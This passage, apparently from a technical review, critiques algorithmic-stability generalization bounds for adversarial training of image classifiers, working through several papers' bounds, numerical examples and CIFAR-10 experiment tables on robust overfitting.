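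In the toy case (L = 1, α = 0.01, T = 10,000, n = 50,000), the step sizes sum to 100. With η = 0.01, the extra term is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, while the term with n is 0.004. At the usual radius of 8/255, η = 0.01 corresponds to an L_z of only about 0.16. With the same L_z and a radius of 1/255, which is one brightness level, the extra term is 0.125, still about 31 times the term with n. The two terms are equal at a radius of about 0.03 brightness levels. So the bound approaches the standard one as the radius shrinks, but in this example it gets close only at radii far too small to matter.

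Xiao and colleagues add the optimization error to this bound. The extra term LηαT grows with every training step, while the optimization error falls more and more slowly. They suggest that robust overfitting begins when the extra term dominates, and they derive a best stopping time from the same sum.

They also consider attacks that miss the worst-case input by up to Δε, and replace ε in the bound with ε + Δε. They take this to explain why training with weak attacks generalizes worse, but concede that Δε is at most 2ε, so the order of the bound does not change. The correction is unnecessary, because the short argument above requires only that x₁ and x₂ lie within ε of x, not that they maximize the loss. The original bound therefore holds for any attack that stays within the radius, and is the same for strong and weak attacks.

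### Linear or square-root growth

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some convex, approximately smooth loss and two datasets that differ in one example, the expected distance between the parameters is at least of order

ηα√T + LαT/n.

The lower bound uses the construction from Bassily's group, with the kinked loss multiplied by η. This loss is piecewise linear, and Xiao and colleagues do not show that it is the adversarial loss of any smooth standard loss. The lower bound therefore applies to approximately smooth losses in general, but not necessarily to adversarial training. Like the original example, the construction produces no generalization gap. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between ε√T and εT, but a lower bound on the distance between parameters does not support the claim that accuracy falls at least as fast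 as ε√T.

The upper bound is also too loose for long runs. The bound of Bassily and colleagues still applies, and its kink term is 2Lα√T, whereas the new bound's is ηαT. The older bound is smaller once T exceeds (2L/η)². With L = 1 and η = 0.01, that happens after 40,000 steps, which is less than one pass over CIFAR-10 with single-image updates. Xiao and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the two theorems together imply that the growth cannot stay linear in T.

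One of their own lemmas gives a still better bound, which they do not derive. Let g and g′ be the gradients of the two runs on a shared example. The lemma states that, for a convex and approximately smooth loss, if ‖g − g′‖ exceeds η by some amount s, then the inner product ⟨g − g′, θ − θ′⟩ is at least s²/β. In the earlier formula for the squared distance after an update, the term −2α⟨g − g′, θ − θ′⟩ then subtracts at least 2α²s² when α ≤ 1/β. The term α²‖g − g′‖² adds α²(s + η)², which is at most 2α²s² + 2α²η². The update therefore adds at most 2α²η² to the squared distance. If the gradients differ by less than η, it adds at most α²η². Summing over T steps and taking the square root, then adding the contribution of the differing example, gives

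expected distance ≤ √2 · ηα√T + 2LαT/n.

This has the same order as the lower bound. The table compares the terms in the toy case with η = 0.01. Since L = 1, each entry is also a contribution to the bound on the gap.

| Steps T | Xiao and colleagues, ηαT | Bassily and colleagues, 2Lα√T | Combined argument, √2·ηα√T | Data term, 2LαT/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
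| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.4 |

At 10,000 steps, the combined argument lowers the extra term from 1.0 to 0.014. After about 125,000 steps, or two and a half passes over the data, the extra term is smaller than the data term, which is also present in standard training. This weakens the case that kinks cause a decline that starts late in training, at least for convex losses and small η. With η = 0.1, the extra term stays larger than the data term for 250 passes.

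The combined argument requires exact attacks, because its lemma applies to true gradients of the adversarial loss. A bad enough attack can cause linear growth. One example is a single weight θ with the loss θx, a clean input x = 0, and an attack that returns −ε when θ is positive and +ε otherwise. This attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Two runs on opposite sides of zero then move apart by 2αε at every step, which equals αη because L_z = 1. An exact attack would push both runs back toward zero. For convex losses, linear growth therefore requires errors in the attack as well as kinks in the loss.

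### Strongly convex and nonconvex losses

If the adversarial loss is strongly convex with curvature at least μ, each update on a shared example multiplies the distance by at most 1 − αμ and then adds at most αη. The distance stops growing once the contraction balances the addition, and Xiao and colleagues obtain

expected gap ≤ Lη/μ + 2L²/(μn).

This bound does not grow with T, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear under strong convexity, although adversarial training could still perform worse than standard training by an amount of order η. The bound helps only if the curvature is substantial. Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, makes a convex loss strongly convex, and they used a weight decay of 0.0005 in their experiments. With μ = 0.0005, η = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound's first term is 20.

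For nonconvex losses, an update on a shared example can multiply the distance by 1 + αβ and add αη. As in Hardt's analysis, the step sizes are at most c/t, and t₀ is a number of early steps that the proof can choose, here between 1 and n. For a loss between 0 and B, the appendix gives

expected gap ≤ B t₀/(n − 1) + (2L² + Lηn)/(β(n − 1)) · (T/t₀)^q, with q = βc.

The theorem in the main text sets t₀ = 1 and c = 1/β, which makes q = 1, so the bound grows linearly with T. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao et al., 2024) restates the result as a bound of order T^q·ε + T^q/n with q between 0 and 1, which matches the appendix with t₀ = 1 and a smaller c. Choosing the best t₀ lowers the power of T further, to q/(q + 1), which gives √T when q = 1. The appendix also includes this version, for runs short enough that the best t₀ is at most n.

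The bound depends heavily on the choice of t₀. With B = L = β = c = 1, η = 0.01 and the toy values of T and n, the theorem in the main text gives a bound of about 100 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. The best t₀, about 2,240 steps, lowers the bound to 0.09. The same formula gives 0.006 for standard training. The bound reaches 1, and so stops being informative, after about 25 passes over the data for adversarial training and about 6,250 for standard training. This difference is real, but only for step sizes of order 1/t.

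The jumps also weaken the guarantee on optimization. For a nonconvex loss and a constant step size of 1/√T, Xiao and colleagues bound the squared length of the gradient at the best step. As T grows, the bound levels off at a value that increases with η instead of going to zero. They add this bound to the one on the gap to explain robust overfitting in the nonconvex case. But the two bounds use different step sizes, 1/√T and 1/(βt), so they do not apply to the same training run.

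### Bounds that depend on the data

These bounds use uniform stability, so they are the same for easy and hard data. Wang, Liu and Gao use on-average stability instead in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*.

The averaging matters when SGD draws the differing example. In the uniform analysis, each run then moves by up to αL, the longest possible step. Wang, Liu and Gao instead bound the average length of a step. They split the gradient on an example into the gradient of the expected loss and a random deviation from it, and assume that the mean squared deviation is at most σ². The gradient of the expected loss cannot stay long for many steps, because following it lowers the expected loss. That loss can fall by at most r, the difference between its value at initialization and its minimum. For a convex loss and a constant step size, the result is

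expected gap ≤ ηαLT + (2αLT/n) · ((1 + √2)σ + 2√(ηL)) + 4L√(αrT)/n.

A low-variance gradient or a good initialization makes this bound smaller. But σ and r appear only in terms divided by n, which were already small, and the term ηαLT is unchanged. In the toy case with η = 0.01, the uniform bound is 1.004, and the new bound is 1.0016 even with σ = 0 and r = 1.

The proof also requires SGD to use each example at most once, so that every gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. The theorem therefore does not cover the long runs in which robust overfitting occurs.

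For nonconvex losses, Wang, Liu and Gao replace β in the exponent with a constant γ that is never larger. It depends on the average curvature of the adversarial loss at initialization, on σ and r, and on the radius. They infer that adversarial training should start from a point with low adversarial loss and low curvature. The theorem has two further restrictions:

- The step sizes are c/t, with c at most 1/(8(β ln T)²). For β = 1 and T = 10,000, c is at most 0.0015 and all the steps together sum to 0.014. With L = 1, the parameters can move at most 0.014 from where they started.
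- The proof writes the difference between two gradients as an integral of second derivatives along the line between the parameter vectors. This fails if the line crosses a kink, where the gradient jumps. The improvement from β to γ is therefore proved only for losses without the kinks that motivated the analysis.

A version of the bound for several passes over the training data uses β again instead of γ. It depends on the data only through the trained model's expected adversarial loss on new examples, which replaces the upper limit B. This makes the bound partly circular as an explanation of robust overfitting, which is a rise in that same loss.

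The experiments support the general point that data matter more persuasively than the formulas do. Wang, Liu and Gao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, after poisoning the images with perturbations of up to 8/255. They poisoned the training and test sets in the same way, so the test data still came from the same source as the training data. Three kinds of poison narrowed the robust generalization gap. One of them, error-minimizing noise, makes each image easier for a network to fit. On CIFAR-100, increasing the strength of another of the three narrowed the gap further.

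No uniform bound can account for the narrower gap, because n, T, the step size and the radius stayed the same. Wang, Liu and Gao prove that poisoning leaves the uniform bound unchanged, but they did not measure σ, r or the curvature, so their experiments do not test whether those quantities explain it. For several of the poisons, they built the perturbations with a network trained on the training and test images together, so the poison may simply have added the same easily learned pattern to both sets.

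They also trained on unpoisoned images at radii from 0 to 8/255. The robust generalization gap increased with the radius and was already large at 2/255. This agrees with the direction of Xiao and colleagues' bound, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism, since a larger radius also makes the task harder and almost any explanation of robust overfitting would predict a larger gap.

### Training on many machines

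Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the convex bound to a network of K machines, or agents, with N examples each. At every step, each agent attacks one of its own examples, updates its parameters, and then takes a weighted average of its parameters and those of its neighbors. Averaging cannot increase the largest distance between corresponding agents in two runs, so the earlier argument carries over:

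expected gap ≤ 2L(L_zε + L/(KN)) · Σα.

This is the bound of Xiao and colleagues with n = KN. In the toy case, ten agents with 50,000 images each would reduce the data term from 0.004 to 0.0004 but leave the extra term at 1.0.

The bound does not depend on the network's layout and covers even agents that never communicate. Hosseini and colleagues measure the gap between each agent's expected loss and its average loss over all the agents' training data. Most of those examples are effectively new to an isolated agent, so its gap is smaller than it would be if measured against only its own examples.

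Hosseini and colleagues tested the bound with logistic regression on synthetic data. Ten agents had ten examples each, with 200 features per example and a tenth of the labels flipped. Over 15 trials, the gap increased with both the radius and the number of steps. It was smaller when every agent communicated with every other than when the agents were isolated. The bound does not predict that difference, which they leave to future work.

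The experiment satisfies the convexity assumption but hardly tests the role of kinks. For logistic regression under an ℓ2 attack, the worst perturbation is always parallel to the weight vector w, so the adversarial loss is ln(1 + exp(−y x·w + ε‖w‖)). Its only kink is at w = 0, so the gradient does not jump once training has left that point. The gap in these runs must therefore grow with the radius for some other reason.

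### Comparing training methods

Zhang and colleagues use the nonconvex bound in *PRBench* to explain why some robust training methods have smaller gaps than others. They derive an approximate smoothness constant for each method's loss and predict that methods with smaller constants generalize better.

Training on random perturbations should do well by this standard, because an average of smooth losses is smooth and has no extra term. Adversarial training can also improve if its loss penalizes the difference between the network's output probabilities for perturbed and unperturbed inputs. The constant can fall if the penalty keeps that difference small, but it rises if the penalty's weight is too large.

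Their constant for adversarial training without a penalty contains a term 2L_f, where L_f bounds how fast the network's output changes with its parameters. This term does not depend on the radius, so even at a radius of zero, where the method is just standard training, the bound keeps an extra term that does not shrink with n. Xiao and colleagues introduced approximate smoothness to avoid this problem.

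The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. The gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy.

| Training method | How it differs from PGD training | Robust test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | – | 49.5% | 25.0 |
| MART | Adds a penalty, with more weight on misclassified examples | 53.8% | 17.4 |
| TRADES | Adds a penalty and computes the classification loss on clean inputs | 53.2% | 16.1 |
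| KL-PGD | Changes only the attack | 48.4% | 14.6 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Adds a penalty on squared differences | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Uniform random noise | Replaces the attack with noise | 0.05% | 0.04 |

The network trained with random noise has almost no robustness on either the training or the test set, so its tiny gap is not evidence of stability under attack. Accuracy under random perturbations is a fairer measure because both methods handle them well. By that measure, the gap at a radius of 0.03 is 11.4 points for PGD training and 4.8 for uniform-noise training, which agrees with the prediction.

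Among the adversarial methods, those with a penalty have smaller gaps than PGD training, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gap of PGD training to its lack of a penalty. KL-PGD is a problem for this explanation because it has no penalty either, yet its gap is more than ten points smaller. It trains on the same classification loss within the same radius and differs only in its attack, which looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities instead of the one that most raises the classification loss. The constant 2L_zε is the same for both methods because it depends on the attack radius, not on how the attack chooses a perturbation within that radius.

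## The view that the attack algorithm makes training unstable

KL-PGD and PGD training share an attack radius and differ only in how they search within it, so any explanation of their different gaps must involve the search. Farnia and Ozdaglar showed in *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) that the way an algorithm handles an inner maximum can change its stability. They studied min-max problems in general, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones.

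### Strongly concave losses and the order of updates

They first assume that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation δ, meaning that it curves downward by at least some ρ > 0 in every direction. They also assume that its gradients change by at most β per unit of change in θ and δ together. There is then a single worst perturbation, and a change in the parameters moves it by at most β/ρ times as much. The gradient of the adversarial loss therefore changes gradually, by at most β√(1 + (β/ρ)²) per unit of change in θ. This makes the adversarial loss smooth, so the bounds of Hardt and colleagues apply to it. (Farnia and Ozdaglar give a smaller constant, β(1 + β/(2ρ)), but their proof does not support it when β/ρ exceeds 4/3.)

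They then compare two algorithms. One solves the maximization fully before each update of the weights, as adversarial training tries to do. The other takes a single gradient step on δ whenever it takes one on θ. With step sizes of c/t on θ, both have bounds of order T^(a/(a+1))/n, where

- a = βc(1 + β/(2ρ)) for full maximization, and
- a = βc(1 + r) for simultaneous updates, where r² is the step size on δ divided by the step size on θ.

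With βc = 1, β/ρ = 10 and r = 1, a is 6 for full maximization and 2 for simultaneous updates. In the toy case (T = 10,000, n = 50,000), the bounds are about 0.05 and 0.01 respectively, leaving out constants. Full maximization has the larger bound because the worst perturbation can move ten times as far as the parameters, and the next weight update depends on that perturbation. Correcting the smoothness constant would widen the difference.

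Simultaneous updates can also be much less stable. For example, when the loss is θ·(z − δ), where z is a data point, and the step size is constant, θ and δ spiral outward and the distance between two runs grows exponentially.

Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments on neural networks all use GANs. On CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of faces, they compared one maximization step per minimization step with 100. With 100 steps, but not with one, a large gap between training and test loss opened after about 30,000 of the 100,000 iterations. These results are only suggestive for adversarial training, because the maximization variable in a GAN is a network that is used for the whole dataset and persists from one step to the next, whereas adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image and then discards it.

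Strong concavity also fails for ordinary classifiers. A ReLU network is linear in its input on each of many small regions, and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is convex in the network's outputs. The loss is therefore convex in the input within each region, whereas the theorem requires it to be strongly concave. Mądry and colleagues also found that PGD reaches many different endpoints, which is evidence against the single maximizer that strong concavity implies. Without strong concavity, Farnia and Ozdaglar still have a bound of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n for simultaneous updates, but none for full maximization.

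### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues proposed a form of simultaneous updating in 2019 to save compute. Their method, free adversarial training, works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and give each a random perturbation within the attack radius.
2. Run one backward pass through the network, which yields the gradient in the weights and the gradient in the pixels together.
3. Use the first gradient to update the weights and the second to move the perturbations, then project the perturbations back into the allowed set.
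4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until the weights have had m updates, then draw a new batch.

Each weight update takes one gradient computation, compared with eleven in ten-step PGD training. The weights also change during the attack, so the perturbation is never fully optimized against the current weights.

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, derive stability bounds for this method without assuming convexity in the weights or concavity in the perturbation. With steps of order c/t, their bound for ordinary adversarial training is of order (T/n)^(λ/(λ+1)), where λ = βc. For free training it is of order T^(λ′/(λ′+1))/n, where

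λ′ = βc(1 + βc/m + sψβ)^(m−1).

Here s is the length of an attack step, and 1/ψ is a lower limit on the length of the pixel gradient. The proof needs this limit because the attack uses only the direction of the gradient, and a small change in the weights can reverse the direction of a very short gradient. Cheng and colleagues conclude that free training can generalize better when T is at most of order n, since its bound then shrinks faster as n grows.

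Their own measurements undermine the comparison. The shortest pixel gradients they recorded were about 0.001 long, so ψ is about 1,000. With β = c = L = 1, m = 4, batches of one image, an ℓ2 radius of 128/255 and attack steps of the same length, λ′ is over 100 million. The bound then reduces to T/(mn), an upper limit on the chance that the run has drawn the differing example. Any algorithm that draws T/m examples satisfies this bound if the loss lies between 0 and 1. In the toy case the bound is 0.05. For ordinary training, the theorem gives 0.9, but the same sampling argument gives T/n = 0.2. At these values, free training looks more stable only because it draws a quarter as many examples.

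The two theorems also rest on different assumptions. The proof for ordinary training allows the two runs' perturbations to be anywhere within the radius. If we instead assume the same lower limit on the pixel gradient and a K-step attack that follows the gradient's direction, Cheng and colleagues' argument for one-step training extends to ordinary training. It gives a bound of order T^(λ″/(λ″+1))/n, with λ″ = βc(1 + sψβ)^K. So the whole bound shrinks with n because of these assumptions, not because of simultaneous updating.

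### Smaller gaps or less fitting

In the experiments, free training does have much smaller gaps. Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method for the same number of weight updates, and tested it against PGD. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255 and the ℓ2 radius 128/255.

| Norm | Training method | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | PGD, ten steps | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
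| ℓ∞ | One-step attack | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 |
| ℓ∞ | Free, m = 4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| ℓ∞ | Free, m = 8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |
| ℓ2 | PGD, ten steps | 100.0% | 65.6% | 34.4 |
| ℓ2 | One-step attack | 89.7% | 59.7% | 30.0 |
| ℓ2 | Free, m = 4 | 86.4% | 66.0% | 20.4 |
| ℓ2 | Free, m = 8 | 74.3% | 65.4% | 8.9 |

Under ℓ∞, free training with m = 8 ends with a gap of 7.4 points, compared with 51.4 for PGD training, and its test accuracy is 4.5 points higher. But most of the reduction in the gap comes from lower training accuracy, and the two methods have similar gaps when their training accuracies are similar. Cheng and colleagues report that ℓ∞ PGD training stopped at epoch 50 has 53.7% robust training accuracy, 47.1% robust test accuracy and a gap of 6.6 points. Fully trained free models with m = 8 and m = 10 have training accuracies of 55.6% and 52.7%, and gaps of 7.4 and 5.8 points.

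Free training's advantage nearly disappears when it fits the training set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, free training with m = 4 reaches 100.0% robust training accuracy under an ℓ2 attack. Its gap is 75.2 points, compared with 77.0 for PGD training. Free training probably reduces overfitting mainly by slowing the fit to the training set.

The benefit to test performance does not depend on the attack used in training. Free-trained networks also did better against Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, and against perturbations computed for other networks. Cheng and colleagues also applied simultaneous updates to TRADES. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the gap fell from 35.3 to 11.4 points while robust test accuracy hardly changed (50.4% and 49.8%). On CIFAR-100 under ℓ2, test accuracy rose from 35.6% to 40.0%.

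### Separating the training attack from the evaluation attack

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, derive a generalization bound that depends on the attack algorithm. They object that approximate smoothness, as Xiao and colleagues use it, gives the same constant for every attack within a given radius. Their analysis distinguishes the training attack π, which perturbs the images on which the network trains, from the evaluation attack J, which perturbs the training or test images on which we measure the network's loss. This loss is the standard loss if J leaves images unchanged and the adversarial loss if J finds the exact worst case. In practice J is often PGD, and it need not match π.

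The property that matters for both attacks is perturbation expansiveness, which measures how far the attack's output moves when the parameters move:

q_c(J) = the largest value of ‖J(x; y, θ) − J(x; y, θ′)‖ / ‖θ − θ′‖

over all examples and all pairs of parameter vectors more than c apart. With c = 0, this is the usual Lipschitz constant, which is infinite for an attack whose output can jump. A positive c leaves out pairs that are extremely close and so keeps the ratio finite. Two perturbed images within an ℓ∞ radius ε of the same original are at most 2ε√D apart, where D is the number of pixel values, so q_c is never more than 2ε√D/c. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, 2ε√D is about 3.5.

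The expansiveness of the training attack affects how fast two runs separate. Suppose the runs are a distance d apart and draw a shared example. The attack gives them training images that differ by at most q_c(π)d. With L_z again limiting how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input, this difference adds at most αL_z q_c(π)d to the distance. The rest of the update behaves as in ordinary training. For step sizes up to 1/β, Tian and Mao obtain

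expected distance ≤ (2L/(nβ)) · Σ G^t, summed from t = 0 to T,

where the growth factor G depends on the standard loss:

- G = 2 + L_z q_c(π)/β in general,
- G = 1 + L_z q_c(π)/β if the loss is convex in θ,
- G = 1 − μ/(2β) + L_z q_c(π)/β if it is strongly convex with curvature at least μ.

In the strongly convex case, G is less than 1 if the attack satisfies q_c(π) < μ/(2L_z). The expected distance then stays below 4L/(n(μ − 2L_z q_c(π))), however long training lasts. With no attack, this bound is twice the corresponding bound of Hardt and colleagues.

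These bounds all contain the factor 1/n, unlike the bound of Xiao and colleagues, but they still include the jump in another form. Xiao and colleagues add a fixed amount αη to the distance at each step, whereas Tian and Mao express the same jump as a multiple of the current distance. They can do this because they set c to the smallest nonzero distance between the two runs. If the runs come very close without coinciding, c is tiny, and an attack that jumps can have an enormous q_c. The general bound is also extremely large over a full training run, even with no attack, because G is at least 2.

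### One pixel and the sign function

The output of sign-PGD can jump even with a single coordinate. For the earlier loss θx with a clean input x = 0, the gradient with respect to the input is θ, so sign-PGD moves the input up if θ is positive and down if θ is negative. After ten steps of 2/255, the input ends at 8/255 or −8/255.

If one run has θ = 0.001 and the other has θ = −0.001, their weights are 0.002 apart and their perturbed inputs are about 0.063 apart, a ratio of 31. If the weights are 0.00001 and −0.00001, the perturbed inputs are still about 0.063 apart, and the ratio is about 3,100. When the gradient crosses zero, the perturbation flips from one end of its range to the other, however small the change in the weight. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes the extreme form of this behavior in a one-step sign attack, which always lands on a corner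 of the allowed set.

Tian and Mao replace the sign of the gradient with tanh(γx), a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1. Its steepest slope is γ, so it gets closer to the sign function as γ grows. With γ = 10 and weights of 0.001 and −0.001, each attack step is about 1% of its full length. The perturbed inputs end about 0.0016 apart, 0.8 times the distance between the weights.

Over several attack steps, the differences compound. If the pixel gradient changes by at most one unit per unit of change in either the weights or the input, Tian and Mao's bound on the expansiveness of PGD is

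(1 + γs)^K − 1

for K steps of size s. With ten steps of 2/255, this is about 1.1 at γ = 10 and 326 at γ = 100. At γ = 100,000 it is so large that only the limit 2ε√D/c is of any use.

However, the jump in this example comes from the inner maximization itself, not from the sign function. The exact worst perturbation for the loss θx is also ε when θ is positive and −ε when θ is negative, so any attack that solves the inner maximization must jump at θ = 0. The tanh attack avoids the jump by perturbing the input less when the gradient is small. Near θ = 0, it therefore raises this loss only slightly less than the worst perturbation does. But a network's pixel gradients may be small nearly everywhere, which would make the tanh attack weak on most inputs.

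### Why the bound levels off under sign-PGD

To turn the distance between two runs into a bound on the gap, Tian and Mao also need the expansiveness of the evaluation attack. The two runs' losses on a test image can differ because their parameters differ and because J perturbs the image differently for each run. This gives

expected gap ≤ (L + L_x q_c*(J)) · (expected distance) + 2ε√D · L_x · Q(c*),

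where L_x limits how fast the loss changes with the input, and Q(c*) is the probability that the runs end less than c* apart. The proof can choose any c* ≥ 0. If J changes gradually with the parameters, c* = 0 removes the last term and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

With sign-PGD as the evaluation attack, no choice of c* makes both terms small without further information about the distances. The first term contains q_c*(J), which can be as large as 2ε√D/c*, so it is small only if c* is much larger than the expected distance. But then most pairs of runs may end closer than c*, which makes Q(c*) large. Tian and Mao take c* = B/√n, where B is the largest possible distance between the runs. As n grows, the first term vanishes and the bound approaches

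2ε√D · L_x · (1 − (expected distance)/B).

This can be as large as 3.5 for CIFAR-10 with L_x = 1. Tian and Mao take it as a sign of an intrinsic difficulty, but they acknowledge that the gap itself may vanish with more data.

The constant probably reflects the proof more than the training. It is largest when the expected distance is zero, yet two identical networks have identical losses under the same attack. It also doesn't depend on how well the attack works. The largest loss over all permitted perturbations changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters, even where the worst perturbation jumps, because the old and new perturbations give the same loss there. If J is always within τ of the largest loss, the losses of two runs a distance d apart differ by at most Ld + τ. Mądry and colleagues found nearly equal losses across PGD restarts, which suggests that τ is often small.

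In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, one sequence of networks got worse under attack and slightly better without it. The extra term in Tian and Mao's formula can explain this difference only if PGD often misses the worst case by a wide margin. The formula does distinguish the two cases, since q_c*(J) is zero for unperturbed images and large for sign-PGD, but the extra term is unnecessary when the attack is accurate.

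### Replacing the sign function in training

Tian and Mao acknowledge that their upper bound "may be inadequate to explain poor generalization" and rely on experiments to connect the two. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 200 epochs with ten-step attacks at a radius of 8/255, using values of γ between 1 and 100,000. They measured error under the training attack, under sign-PGD and without an attack.

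On CIFAR-10 with γ = 100,000, robust overfitting under the training attack begins after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, as it does with sign-PGD. With γ = 10, the late rise in test error disappears. The final gaps narrow as γ decreases under all three error measures, and the other two datasets show similar trends. Training with the raw gradient, without sign or tanh, also keeps the gap small throughout.

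But networks trained with smoother attacks remain vulnerable to sign-PGD, even on their own training images. When γ is small, their training error is far higher under sign-PGD than under the attack used to train them. So the late rise disappears in networks that never learned to resist the stronger attack.

Changing sign to tanh(10x) makes the attack both less expansive and weaker. If a pixel's gradient is 0.001, ten steps move it by about 0.2 brightness levels, while sign-PGD can move it by 8. The weaker attack alone could explain the smaller gap. Wang, Liu and Gao also found that the gap shrank when they reduced the attack radius. Separating the two explanations would require a smooth attack that raises the training loss as much as sign-PGD does, for example by taking larger steps. If robust overfitting disappeared under that attack, the case that expansiveness causes it would be much stronger.

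The results do count against one of Xiao and colleagues' claims, that weaker training attacks lead to worse generalization. Training with weaker attacks gives smaller generalization gaps in Tian and Mao's experiments, as does training with the one-step attack in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Test error can still be higher with a weak attack, because a small gap doesn't help much when training error is large.

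Free training also counts against the idea that the sign function is the main cause of instability. Under ℓ∞, its attack moves by the sign of the gradient too, in steps the size of the full radius, but its gap with m = 8 is only 7.4 points.

### A family of steepest-ascent attacks

Overfitting does not require the sign function either. Tian and Mao derive sign-PGD as one member of a family of attacks. At each step, an attacker approximates the loss by a straight-line function of the input and picks the step v that raises it most, subject to a limit on the p-norm of v. If g is the pixel gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1, the best step points along

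G_p(g) = sign(g) · |g|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1),

with the sign, absolute value and power applied to each pixel separately. Three cases show how the attacks differ:

- At p = ∞, every pixel moves by the same amount, which is sign-PGD.
- At p = 2, the step follows the gradient but has a fixed length.
- At p = 1, only the pixel with the largest gradient moves.

All the attacks stay within the same ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, larger p tends to give larger gaps, and nearly all the attacks with p ≥ 1.3 give gaps above 30 points. The test error rises late in training at p = 2 and p = 6, but not at p = 1. Cheng and colleagues likewise found a gap of 34.4 points in ℓ2 training, where the attack steps follow the normalized gradient.

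Tian and Mao explain the trend with a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of G_p, which measures how abruptly G_p can change. If every entry of the gradient has size at least r, the constant is at least 1/(r·D^(1/p)). For CIFAR-10, this bound is 1/(3,072r) at p = 1, about 1/(55r) at p = 2, and 1/r at p = ∞. The bound increases with p, as the gaps do.

However, a lower bound does not establish the actual order, and at p = 1 it is badly misleading. When two pixels nearly tie for the largest gradient, a tiny change in the weights can switch the entire step from one pixel to the other. The Lipschitz constant at p = 1 is therefore infinite, even when no gradient entry is close to zero. The attack that avoids overfitting does as badly on this measure as sign-PGD.

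The p = 1 attack is also extremely weak. Tian and Mao choose step sizes so that the set of allowed steps has the same volume for every p. At p = 1 the step size is about 8.9, while pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a single step pushes one pixel value to the edge of its permitted range. Starting from the clean image, ten steps can change at most ten of its 3,072 pixel values. Training on such images is close to ordinary training, which would explain the lack of robust overfitting without expansiveness. Tian and Mao also find that sign-PGD is the strongest attack in the family, so here too stronger attacks go with larger generalization gaps.

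### The accuracy cost of robustness

Adversarially trained networks usually classify clean images less accurately than ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some of this gap is unavoidable, and constructed data distributions on which robustness and standard accuracy conflict. Tian and Mao suggest that the gap might instead be a side effect of the sign function, because error on clean test images falls as γ decreases.

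These results fit the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness just as well, since the networks with small γ are more accurate on clean images and less robust to sign-PGD. As γ approaches zero, the attack stops changing the image and adversarial training becomes ordinary training, so clean error should fall. Showing that the sign function is responsible would require a network trained with a smoother attack to be as robust against strong attacks as a sign-trained one and more accurate on clean images.

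Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that at least part of the harm is avoidable, but for a different reason. Free training with m = 4 and PGD training both use the sign function, but on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, free training reaches 85.9% clean and 46.3% robust test accuracy, compared with 84.7% and 43.7% for PGD training at the end of its run.

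## The view that robust overfitting comes from the data or the training objective

Most of the changes that narrowed the gap in these experiments also kept the network from fitting its training set closely. This confounds tests of a stability account, but several other groups think it is why the gap narrowed. In their view, a network can fit some attacked images only by memorizing them, and memorizing them makes it less robust on new images.

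### Labels that demand too much certainty

CIFAR-10 labels are one-hot, so they give probability 1 to one class and 0 to the other nine. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argue that such a label is wrong for some attacked images. An attack may move a photo of a cat that looks a little like a dog near the boundary between the two classes. A good classifier should then split its probability between them, but the label still gives cat probability 1. Late in training, the network fits that label by memorizing the photo, and robust test accuracy falls.

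They offer two observations in support. Robust overfitting did not occur at small attack radii, where an attack cannot make an image very ambiguous. The same images also tended to be hard for different networks. When the training images were ranked by adversarial loss, the rankings from two independently trained networks had a correlation of 0.85. Both observations could have causes other than the labels, though. The bound of Xiao and colleagues also predicts less overfitting at small radii, and an image can be hard for every network even when nothing is wrong with its label.

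Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, try to quantify the problem. If an attack turns a clear picture of a dog into one that is a dog with probability 90%, they count its one-hot label as 10% noise. They also bound the total noise from below. Let p be the true probability of the assigned label given the image, and let q be the average of p over the clean training images. With high probability, the share of wrong labels after the attack is at least

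(ε/2)(1 − q)(σ₁/G) − (ε²/4)σ₂ − (a term of order 1/√n),

where G limits how fast p changes with the image, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the smallest and largest curvature of p near the training images. The guaranteed noise grows with the radius while the radius is small, and it is larger for ambiguous images.

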